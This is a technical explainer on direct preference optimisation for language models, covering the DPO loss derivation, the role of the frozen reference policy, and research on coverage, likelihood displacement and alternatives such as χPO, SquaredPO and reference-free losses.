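# Direct preference optimisation with one reference policy or several

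## Preference pairs, the reference policy and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards the chosen one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way of fitting a language model to human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rates DPO slightly below reinforcement learning in performance, but says that developers of leading models still use it and related methods extensively because they are simple.

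The DPO formula compares the model being trained with a fixed second model, the reference policy, and measures only how far the trained model has moved from it. Most practitioners use one reference, a copy of the model from the start of training. Some researchers have since proposed using several references at once, and others have proposed using none.

### Policies and log-probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Seen this way, as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x, the model is a policy, a term that comes from reinforcement learning. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

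π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Practitioners therefore work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The same response has a log-probability of −69.3 nats. A difference of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability, and 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000.

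A response can have a high log-probability without being good. Longer responses nearly always have lower log-probabilities than short ones, because their probabilities are products of more factors below one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a summary's log-probability under an ordinary fine-tuned model predicted which of two summaries people preferred. On summaries from their best models, it did no better than chance. Training therefore needs another source of human judgement, and DPO uses preference pairs.

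### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen response and a rejected response. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts as prompts and short summaries as responses, paid labellers to choose between the summaries, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Many later datasets use an AI judge instead. For *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, the developers drew four responses per prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the lower-rated responses. This produced 271,409 pairs for the smaller of the two main models.

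The labels are noisy. On a subset of their comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A usable model of choice therefore has to predict probabilities, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is closely related to chess ratings. It gives every response a hidden score, here called the reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

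P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The predicted choices depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change them. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward for a prompt. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

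### Reward maximisation with a penalty

RLHF uses the comparisons in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They adjust it to make the observed choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over the pairs. They then let the policy generate responses, score these with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. The quantity they maximise, for each prompt, is

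average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. In this formula it is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses drawn from the policy. It is called the reverse KL divergence because the average is over the policy's responses rather than the reference's. The coefficient β is positive, and the objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence from π_ref. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference and the less the reward influences it.

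Penalising a policy for moving away from the reference model helps keep its output close to ordinary English. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) left out this penalty and trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, using a classifier fitted to Amazon reviews as the reward. The model wrote nearly the same gibberish for every passage, such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness gave different gibberish with the same score, so randomness alone could not replace the penalty.

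In that experiment the reward measured sentiment, as intended, but not grammar or sense. Ziegler and colleagues write that on their style tasks they asked people to judge style and relied on the KL term to keep responses coherent and on topic. The reference therefore helped define a good response as well as restraining training, which is one reason why the choice of reference, or of several, might matter.

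A reward model fitted to human choices is also reliable only on text resembling what the labellers compared. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different values of β against an early version of their reward model, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimisation, but further optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this exploitation of reward-model errors as the reason for the penalty.

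The KL penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this distribution collapse and argues that the penalty prevents it by giving the policy a whole distribution to match.

The method worked, but it needed a lot of compute. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy, the reward model and another network that predicts future reward were all the same size, and the reinforcement-learning stage for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning but keeps the reference policy.

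### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the same objective. Take one prompt and suppose that the policy could be any distribution over responses at all. The objective is then the average, over the policy's responses, of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β = log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β))]

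The expression under π(y | x) on the right is nearly a probability distribution. It is never negative, but its values over all responses do not add up to one. Call their sum Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) makes a proper distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence from the policy to that distribution, minus log Z(x). The last term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is

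π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. An invented example with three possible responses shows the effect.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.5 |
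|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, B is the most probable response, although C has the higher reward, because the reference policy gives C a low probability. Halving β makes C the most probable by a wide margin. A response with a reference probability of zero would keep a probability of zero whatever its reward.

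None of this was new in 2023, and Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work. The trouble with using it directly is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. The model of Ziegler and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote continuations of 24 tokens, which makes more than 10¹¹² candidates for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues' step was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

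r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

This still contains Z(x). But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and the two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same number for both, so it cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[π_opt(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π_opt(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

The table confirms this. At β = 1, log(0.343/0.10) is 1.23 for C and log(0.379/0.30) is 0.23 for B. The difference is 1, which equals the gap between their rewards, and it can be calculated without Z(x).

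The final step puts the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown optimal one, and adjusts it until the observed choices are as probable as possible. For a single pair the loss is

−log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

where every probability is conditional on the prompt. Training minimises the average over all pairs. It is the loss of the old reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) where the network's output used to be.

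That expression, β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference's, is the implicit reward, which is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference gives every response some probability, then for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward yields the same predictions about choices, so the substitution loses no generality. The implicit reward can differ from the original by an amount that varies with the prompt but not with the response, so implicit rewards for responses to different prompts are not comparable.

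The equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, under the Bradley–Terry model and with an unrestricted policy. A real network trained on finitely many pairs only approximates it. In a sentiment task with a known true reward, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and with other methods over 22 training runs. They plotted the reward each policy earned against its KL divergence from the reference. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, even against PPO with access to the true reward. Because the DPO loss never computes a KL divergence, this is decent evidence that the derivation works for a real network, though only on one small task with movie reviews.

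### The margin form of the loss

The loss has four log-probabilities in it, and regrouping them makes it much easier to read. Let the policy margin be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response under the policy, and let the reference margin be the same difference under the reference. Then

loss = −log σ(β × (policy margin − reference margin))

Rafailov and colleagues' published code computes the loss in this order, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) writes the loss in the same order from the start.

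Suppose that β is 0.1, and that before training the model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −85 and the rejected one −80. The policy margin is −5, and so is the reference margin, because the reference is a copy of the same model. The difference between the margins is therefore zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, as it is for every pair before training. After some training, the policy gives the chosen response −84 and the rejected one −89. The policy margin is now +5, the difference is 10, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. If the reference margin had been +5 instead, the difference for this same policy would be zero and its loss on this pair would still be 0.69.

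A larger β lets the policy express the same preference while departing less from the reference. For the policy to imply a 73% preference for the chosen response, that response's implicit reward must be 1 higher than the rejected response's, so the policy's margin must exceed the reference's by 1/β nats. That is 10 nats at β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, and 2 nats at β = 0.5, the paper's setting for summarisation. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes changed β during a run to hit a target divergence, but in DPO, as Lambert points out, the developer fixes the trade-off in advance through β.

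Values of β are not always comparable between papers. *Tulu 3* used β = 5 in a variant that divides each response's log-probabilities by its length in tokens, so the effective value for a 50-token response is 0.1 per nat. The margin form still holds, with per-token averages in place of sums.

The loss depends only on margins, so it does not determine the probability of either response. A policy that gives the chosen response a log-probability of −95 and the rejected one −100 has the same margin of +5, and the same loss, as the policy above, even though both responses are less likely than before training. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities commonly fall, with the rejected response falling further.

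### The frozen reference

"Frozen" means that training updates the policy but never the reference's parameters, so the reference margin of a given pair stays the same throughout training.

The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which is a pretrained model trained further on examples of good responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as already standard practice in RLHF, where the reference keeps the updated policy close to the model it started from. Rafailov and colleagues add another reason, which is that in the textbook procedure the SFT model generates the responses people compare, so the reference is the distribution the pairs came from. They had no such model for a dialogue dataset whose responses came from an unknown large model, so they trained an off-the-shelf model with 2.8 billion parameters on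 the chosen responses alone and used it as the reference. This was meant to narrow the gap between the reference and the model that produced the data.

That second reason has weakened. Of the Tülu 3 pairs built on prompts from the supervised stage, 96,911 had both responses from other models, and 19,444 included one from the model in training. Lambert gives a starker example, in which the chosen responses for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a very small Qwen 3 model. The policy's starting point did not generate such data. It is still sensible to keep the policy close to that starting point, but the sampling argument is no longer a reason to choose it over other references.

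Because the reference and the dataset both stay fixed, the reference's log-probabilities need to be computed only once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes running the reference over the whole dataset before training, storing two numbers per pair, and removing the model from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this frees about 140 gigabytes. Lambert puts the saving at half of peak memory compared with keeping both models loaded. However, using stored scores means the reference cannot be updated during the run, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026).

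At four bytes per number, the scores for all 271,409 pairs of the smaller Tülu 3 model would fill only about two megabytes. Each additional reference would need one more scoring pass and another two megabytes, so hardware doesn't prevent the use of several.

The DPO loss takes only one reference margin for each pair. Suppose two references give the pair from the worked example margins of −5 and +3, and the policy's margin is +5. Relative to the first reference, the policy has moved 10 nats towards the chosen response, and its loss is 0.31. Relative to the second, it has moved 2 nats, and its loss is 0.60. The derivation doesn't determine which loss to use in training, because it began from an objective with a single π_ref. Anyone with several references must either combine their margins into one number for each pair or compute a separate loss for each reference and add the losses. Whether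 either approach is worthwhile depends first on how well a single frozen reference works.

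## The case for one frozen reference

The usual argument for a single frozen reference is that the preference pairs determine the direction in which the policy moves, while the reference only keeps that movement steady. If so, the reference does not need to be specialised for the task, and a copy of the starting model is enough. The gradient of the DPO loss fully supports the claim about direction, but the claim about steadiness is only partly true.

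### The gradient of the loss

Training lowers the loss through many small changes to the policy's parameters, and the gradient gives the direction and size of each change. Write z for β × (policy margin − reference margin), so that the loss on a pair is −log σ(z). Its slope with respect to z is −σ(−z). Because the reference is frozen, z depends on the parameters only through the policy margin. A training step on one pair therefore moves the parameters in proportion to

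β × w × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)]

where w = σ(β × (reference margin − policy margin)).

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the policy margin fastest. The reference enters only through w, the pair's weight, which lies between 0 and 1. Using another reference, or a blend of several, therefore changes the weight of each pair but not the direction in which it pushes the policy.

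Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −124, a reference margin of 4.

| Stage | β | Policy margin | Loss | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.1 | 4 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Later | 0.1 | 24 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Later, smaller β | 0.01 | 24 | 0.598 | 0.450 |

At β = 0.1, a pair on which the policy has moved 20 nats beyond the reference has lost three quarters of its influence, and training effort shifts to pairs where the policy has made less progress. If those other pairs dragged this policy margin down to −16, the weight would climb to 0.881. At β = 0.01 the same 20-nat lead hardly matters, and the policy would need a lead of 200 nats to bring the weight down to 0.119. (The step also contains β as a plain factor, but optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and largely cancel it.)

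The weight w seems to be necessary. Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version that gave every pair equal weight throughout training, and found that the language model could degenerate. However, w measures the policy's progress from the reference rather than whether the policy prefers the chosen response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses the difficulty this causes for pairs on which the reference is wrong.

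### Starting the policy at the reference

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the ratio π/π_ref is 1 for every response, so every implicit reward is β log 1 = 0. All pairs therefore start with a weight of 0.5, and any later implicit reward comes from training. The training software that *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) audits uses a copy by default.

With a different reference, pairs no longer share a common starting point. Suppose another model assigns the same pair log-probabilities of −150 and −134, a margin of −16. The untrained policy's margin of 4 is 20 nats higher, so the pair has a weight of 0.119 before any training. If the other model's margin were 24, the weight would start at 0.881. Some of these differences may reflect quality, but two models can also differ by tens of nats on a long response because of style or formatting.

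The choice of reference also changes the meaning of the penalised objective behind DPO. If all responses to a prompt have the same reward, the optimal policy is the reference itself. In that case, the policy should stay unchanged if the reference is a copy of the starting policy, but should turn into the reference if that is a different model.

*Pre-DPO* (2025) treats the unequal weights as an advantage. The method trains a policy once, then uses the result as the reference for a second run from the original starting point, so that pairs the trained model ranks the same way as the labels get more weight. That reference closely resembles the policy, which may be why the method works. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that a stronger reference improved results only when it was similar to the model in training.

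### The ridge-regression analogy

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, give the most direct argument for expecting little from the reference. They compare it with the penalty in ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear formula to data. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise

(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (squared distance from b to b_ref), with b_ref = 0

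Ridge regression pulls coefficients toward the zero vector to keep them from becoming enormous when the data determine them poorly. Statisticians don't expect the zero vector to be a good answer or to contain anything worth learning. They put their effort into choosing the penalty strength λ, and they rarely use several promising target vectors, each with its own λ. Wu and Echarghaoui think preference training is similar. In their view, the preference pairs supply most of the signal, the reference is a check on grammatical coherence and regularity, and one reference is enough. They reached this view after single references beat nearly all of the mixtures they tested.

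The analogy is helpful, but it also shows where the reference could matter. With uncorrelated predictors, the ridge estimate of one coefficient is

b = (s × b_data + λ × b_ref) / (s + λ)

where b_data is the value that fits the data best and s measures how much the data bear on that coefficient. With s = 900 and λ = 100, nine tenths of the answer comes from the data. With s = 0, the answer is b_ref. A preference dataset contains two responses per prompt out of an astronomical number, so most of what a language model could write resembles the second case. There the policy needs something much better than a zero vector to fall back on. A check on grammatical coherence is already a bigger job than b_ref has in ridge regression.

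The strength of the penalty matters a good deal, as expected if the reference is mainly a regulariser. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained two 7-billion-parameter models with different penalty strengths (β) and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4's own. The model based on Mistral scored 7.57 before DPO, 14.03 with β = 0.1 and 16.25 with β = 0.01, but only 12.36 with β = 0.005. The other, from the Tulu 2 project, peaked at 10.46 with β = 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. As with λ, too strong a penalty limited improvement, while too weak a penalty made training unstable. Removing the reference from the loss did not beat DPO with a tuned β.

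A larger comparison also favours standard DPO, though less clearly than its main result suggests. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five runs each, on grade-school maths problems. None was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8% correct. SimPO, which drops the reference and divides log-probabilities by response length, was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. But the significance threshold was strict (p below 0.0026), and ORPO, which also has no reference, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO without meeting it. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO beat DPO by 85.8% to 83.9%, but a software fault made repeated runs identical, so each method effectively had only one run. Li's results are good evidence that most changes to the loss bring little improvement, but they don't establish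 that the reference is indispensable.

### What the loss leaves unpenalised

The DPO loss has no term equivalent to a ridge penalty, which applies to every coefficient, including those the data do not affect. The reference appears in the loss only through the margins of the training pairs, so calling it a regulariser needs some qualification.

As the policy moves away from the reference, w shrinks but never becomes negative, so a pair never pulls the policy back. In theory a stopping point exists because judges disagree. If 73% of judges preferred the chosen response, and the dataset contained the pair many times with labels in those proportions, the opposing pushes would balance when the policy margin was 1/β nats above the reference margin. But most datasets contain a pair once, with one label, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. The IPO variant can pull the policy back, because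 it penalises the squared difference between a target of 1/(2β) and the amount by which the policy margin exceeds the reference margin. IPO was among the 19 variants that brought no significant gain in Li's comparison.

The loss depends only on margins, so it also stays the same when the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same amount. The policy in the worked example could reach its margin of 24 with log-probabilities of −130 and −154, both lower than at the start. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must have gained the probability that these two lost, but the loss is the same whichever responses gained it.

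The log-probability of the chosen response can fall while the preference loss is also falling, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. It happens even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token responses. When the chosen and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen one.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the derivation. If t is the ratio π/π_ref for one response, that response contributes β × π_ref × t log t to the KL penalty. The expression t log t is zero at t = 1, negative between 0 and 1, and lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37. This dip cannot make the full KL divergence negative, because probability taken from one response goes to others and raises their contributions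 by at least as much.

Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss follows from a different objective, which penalises departures from the reference only for responses in the dataset. Unseen responses can gain probability without penalty. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every response in the data, the best policy under this objective gives each response in the data, including the chosen ones, at most 37% of its reference probability. Because both objectives lead to the same loss, a low loss is not evidence that the policy has stayed close to the reference on unseen responses.

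### Coverage

Two papers from mid-2024 began the theoretical case against relying on the DPO loss to keep a policy near its reference. Both concern coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent those a trained policy might produce.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the reference generated the data and define global coverage as follows: for every policy π, prompt x and response y,

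π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for some constant C. They prove that DPO needs this condition to guarantee anything about the penalised objective. Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference produces only the first two. Suppose DPO learns the rewards of those two almost perfectly, with each implicit reward too low by 0.01. At β = 0.1, that error multiplies both probabilities by e⁻⁰·¹, or 0.905. The missing 9.5% goes to the third response, which the reference never produces, and the reverse KL divergence is infinite.

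Reinforcement learning avoids this outcome because it samples from the policy during training. Once the policy starts producing the third response, the KL term penalises it. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores never exceed R′ in absolute value, the divergence stays below 2R′/β, so the reference needs to cover only policies within that distance.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so an infinite divergence is a limiting case, and in practice C is finite but enormous. For example, the reference might give a 100-token response a probability of 8 × 10⁻³¹, and for a policy that always produced that response the ratio would exceed 10³⁰. When global coverage holds, the bound on the shortfall from the best policy is proportional to C times the square root of the reward error. At such large values of C the bound guarantees nothing, though the method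 may still work.

Measurements suggest the gap is real, though. Song and colleagues built HyPO, a hybrid that adds to the DPO loss a reverse-KL penalty computed on responses sampled from the policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence from the reference was 69.0 under DPO and 49.0 under HyPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the summaries' win rates were 44.4% for DPO and 50.5% for HyPO.

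Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) go further in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* and argue that even a properly enforced KL penalty is too weak. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under that penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to roughly exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a single mistaken reward can turn a rare response into the usual one.

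Their example has four responses and only two candidate reward functions, which differ on two rare responses, B and C. With ten pairs, about 12% of datasets contain neither B nor C. The two functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. At β = 0.2 their formulas give these probabilities:

| Response | Reference | True reward | Mistaken reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
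| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | | | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The DPO-trained policy puts more than half of its probability on a worthless response that is absent from the data, and ends up worse than the reference. Both responses in the data, A and D, lose probability, so this is also a case of displacement.

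The last column shows χPO, Huang and colleagues' alternative to DPO. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which adds a chi-squared divergence penalty. This limits the multiplication to about 1 + R/β, or 11 instead of 22,000. How much data χPO needs depends on how well the reference covers the one policy the developer hopes to match, whereas for DPO it depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. A larger β would protect DPO here, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no value of β works well.

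### Replies and later measurements

Defenders of DPO can fairly answer part of this criticism by saying that some fall in the chosen response's probability is expected. Suppose the developer first fine-tunes the reference on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue. If the fit is good, the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is the negative of the forward KL divergence, so it is never positive. Any change to the policy away from the reference therefore lowers the chosen responses' log-probabilities on average. *From r to Q* (2024) makes a similar argument and finds that without the fine-tuning stage, the implicit rewards of chosen responses stay above zero. It also concedes that DPO then favours extrapolated responses over all the data, which could cause overfitting.

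Song and colleagues object that references usually generate both responses in a pair, rather than only the good ones, but they agree that displacement can be useful. They simulated 100 possible responses described by 16 shared features and trained a policy on pairs drawn from only 50 of the responses. The chosen responses lost probability, while the best response, which was not in the data, gained it, because the policy could estimate its quality from the shared features. When they removed the shared features, unseen responses gained probability regardless of their reward. Whether displacement does harm therefore depends on how well the model generalises, which the reference does not control.

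Later work has narrowed down where the harm is likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on test data as well as training data, and links it to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made mathematics and reasoning worse. Only a few responses to a maths problem are correct, so displaced probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

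The drop in the chosen response's likelihood varies in size. *ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards throughout the training of a vision-language model and found that the chosen response's reward rose at first and then fell to about +2, while the rejected response's reward fell to −25. Nearly all of the final margin came from suppressing the rejected response. A reward of +2 means the chosen response is still more likely than under the reference, so this is not displacement as *Unintentional Unalignment* defines it.

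To measure the effect of training for too long, Pipano and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Reddit summaries with β = 0.01 and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model. Their method, SquaredPO, replaces the t log t in the penalty with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, so the penalty no longer rewards a fall in probability.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
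|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

This is over-optimisation, in which further training on the objective makes the responses worse. The frozen reference did not prevent it. Among chosen responses that lost probability during the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three passes, which is consistent with a gradient that never reverses direction.

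The result covers one dataset and one very low β, and it is weaker evidence against ordinary practice than the bottom row suggests. After a single pass the three methods were about equal, so a developer who stopped there would have lost little by using DPO. SquaredPO avoided damage, but it never did noticeably better than the starting model.

A common remedy is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term that raises the probability of the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the fall in chosen log-probability largely disappears with such a term, although it did not test the same setup without the term. Huang and colleagues prove that adding the term does not prevent over-optimisation in general. It fails on the four-response example above because raising the probability of responses in the data does not correct a mistaken reward for a response outside the data.

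The other remedy is better data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO when the developer collects fresh pairs from the current policy after each round of training. With large enough batches, each update produces a policy whose responses cover the target better, which makes the next update more accurate. A learner that samples only from the starting policy needs at least a number of pairs proportional to the coverage coefficient.

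These criticisms concern how the DPO loss keeps a policy near its reference, and they give little reason to use more than one reference. HyPO, χPO and SquaredPO all keep a single frozen reference but constrain the policy to it differently. A second reference would change the weights on the training pairs, but the loss would still contain no term for responses outside those pairs.

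## The case for weakening, updating or removing the reference

In DPO, a pair's weight falls as the policy margin grows relative to the reference margin, even if the policy still favours the rejected response. Many researchers think this hinders training. They have proposed lowering β, dropping the reference, updating it during training, mixing it with a fixed margin or replacing it with a better model.

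### Pairs on which the reference favours the rejected response

Suppose the reference margin on a pair is −10, so the reference gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. After some training, the policy margin is −2. The policy still gives the rejected response about seven times the probability of the chosen one, but its margin is 8 nats higher than the reference's. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to σ(−0.8), or 0.310. Without a reference, the weight would depend only on the policy margin and would be σ(0.2), or 0.550.

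Yuan, Yu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. To see how often the conditions for it occur, they computed reference margins on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 AI-judged pairs, under three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Stronger models had negative margins less often, but even the strongest, which had already gone through preference training without a reference, had them on about 45% of pairs.

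Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid-DPO, replaces the reference margin with max(0, reference margin). In the example, the reference margin becomes 0 and the weight returns to 0.550, while a pair with a positive reference margin gets the same weight as in DPO. (They shorten the name to HyPO, which is also the name of Song and colleagues' unrelated method.) With the same starting model and settings, the policy favoured the chosen response on 60.4% of held-out pairs under Hybrid-DPO, compared with 55.9% under DPO. GPT-4 preferred the Hybrid-DPO model's answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time.

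The paper's main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, is much larger, but the full method also uses a stronger reference and requires the policy to beat it by an extra 10 nats. On the Llama 3 models, the full method scored 8.9 points above DPO on average, and removing both additions lowered its score by 4.2 points. The change to the reference margin alone therefore accounts for roughly half of the gain.

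A negative policy margin is not always a mistake, though. Longer responses have lower log-probabilities, so the margin may be negative only because the chosen response is longer. The objective behind DPO also doesn't require the policy to rank every pair by reward. In the earlier example with three responses, the optimal policy at β = 1 ranked B above C even though C had the higher reward. Premature satisfaction is a fault only if the developer wants the labels to override the reference. Some labels are wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Hybrid-DPO may amplify the error when the reference correctly disagrees with such a label.

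### Lowering β

The simplest way to weaken the reference is to lower β. At β = 0.01, the example pair has a weight of 0.480, close to the 0.505 it has with no reference, so premature satisfaction almost disappears.

The β sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan shows the benefits and risks of weakening the reference. The sweep started from two models, and the projects that released them had both used β = 0.1 for DPO. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 scores and the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs on which the trained policy favoured the chosen response.

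| β | Mistral score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

At β = 0.1, both policies ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, much as the critics would expect. Lowering β kept improving the ranking, but the scores peaked and then fell. The Tulu 2 model ranked 68.0% of pairs correctly at β = 0.005, but by then it could no longer write usable answers. Correct ranking is a poor guide to quality, so the number of wrongly ranked pairs is weak evidence against the reference.

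Liu, Liu and Cohan traced the damage to individual tokens. At low β, the probabilities of a small group of tokens moved far from the reference, with some average log-probabilities falling by around 10 nats. Among common tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which ends an answer, had the largest drop, and the answers became longer. The DPO loss adds up log-probabilities over a whole response, so it does not prevent an extreme change in a single token.

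### Removing the reference

If the reference margin is always zero, the loss becomes −log σ(β × policy margin). Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that this loss corresponds to maximising

average reward + β × entropy of the policy

where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The same objective results from a reference that gives every possible response equal probability. Such a reference is a very poor model of text. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, there are tens of thousands of times as many 101-token responses as 100-token ones, so nearly all the probability goes to the longest responses allowed.

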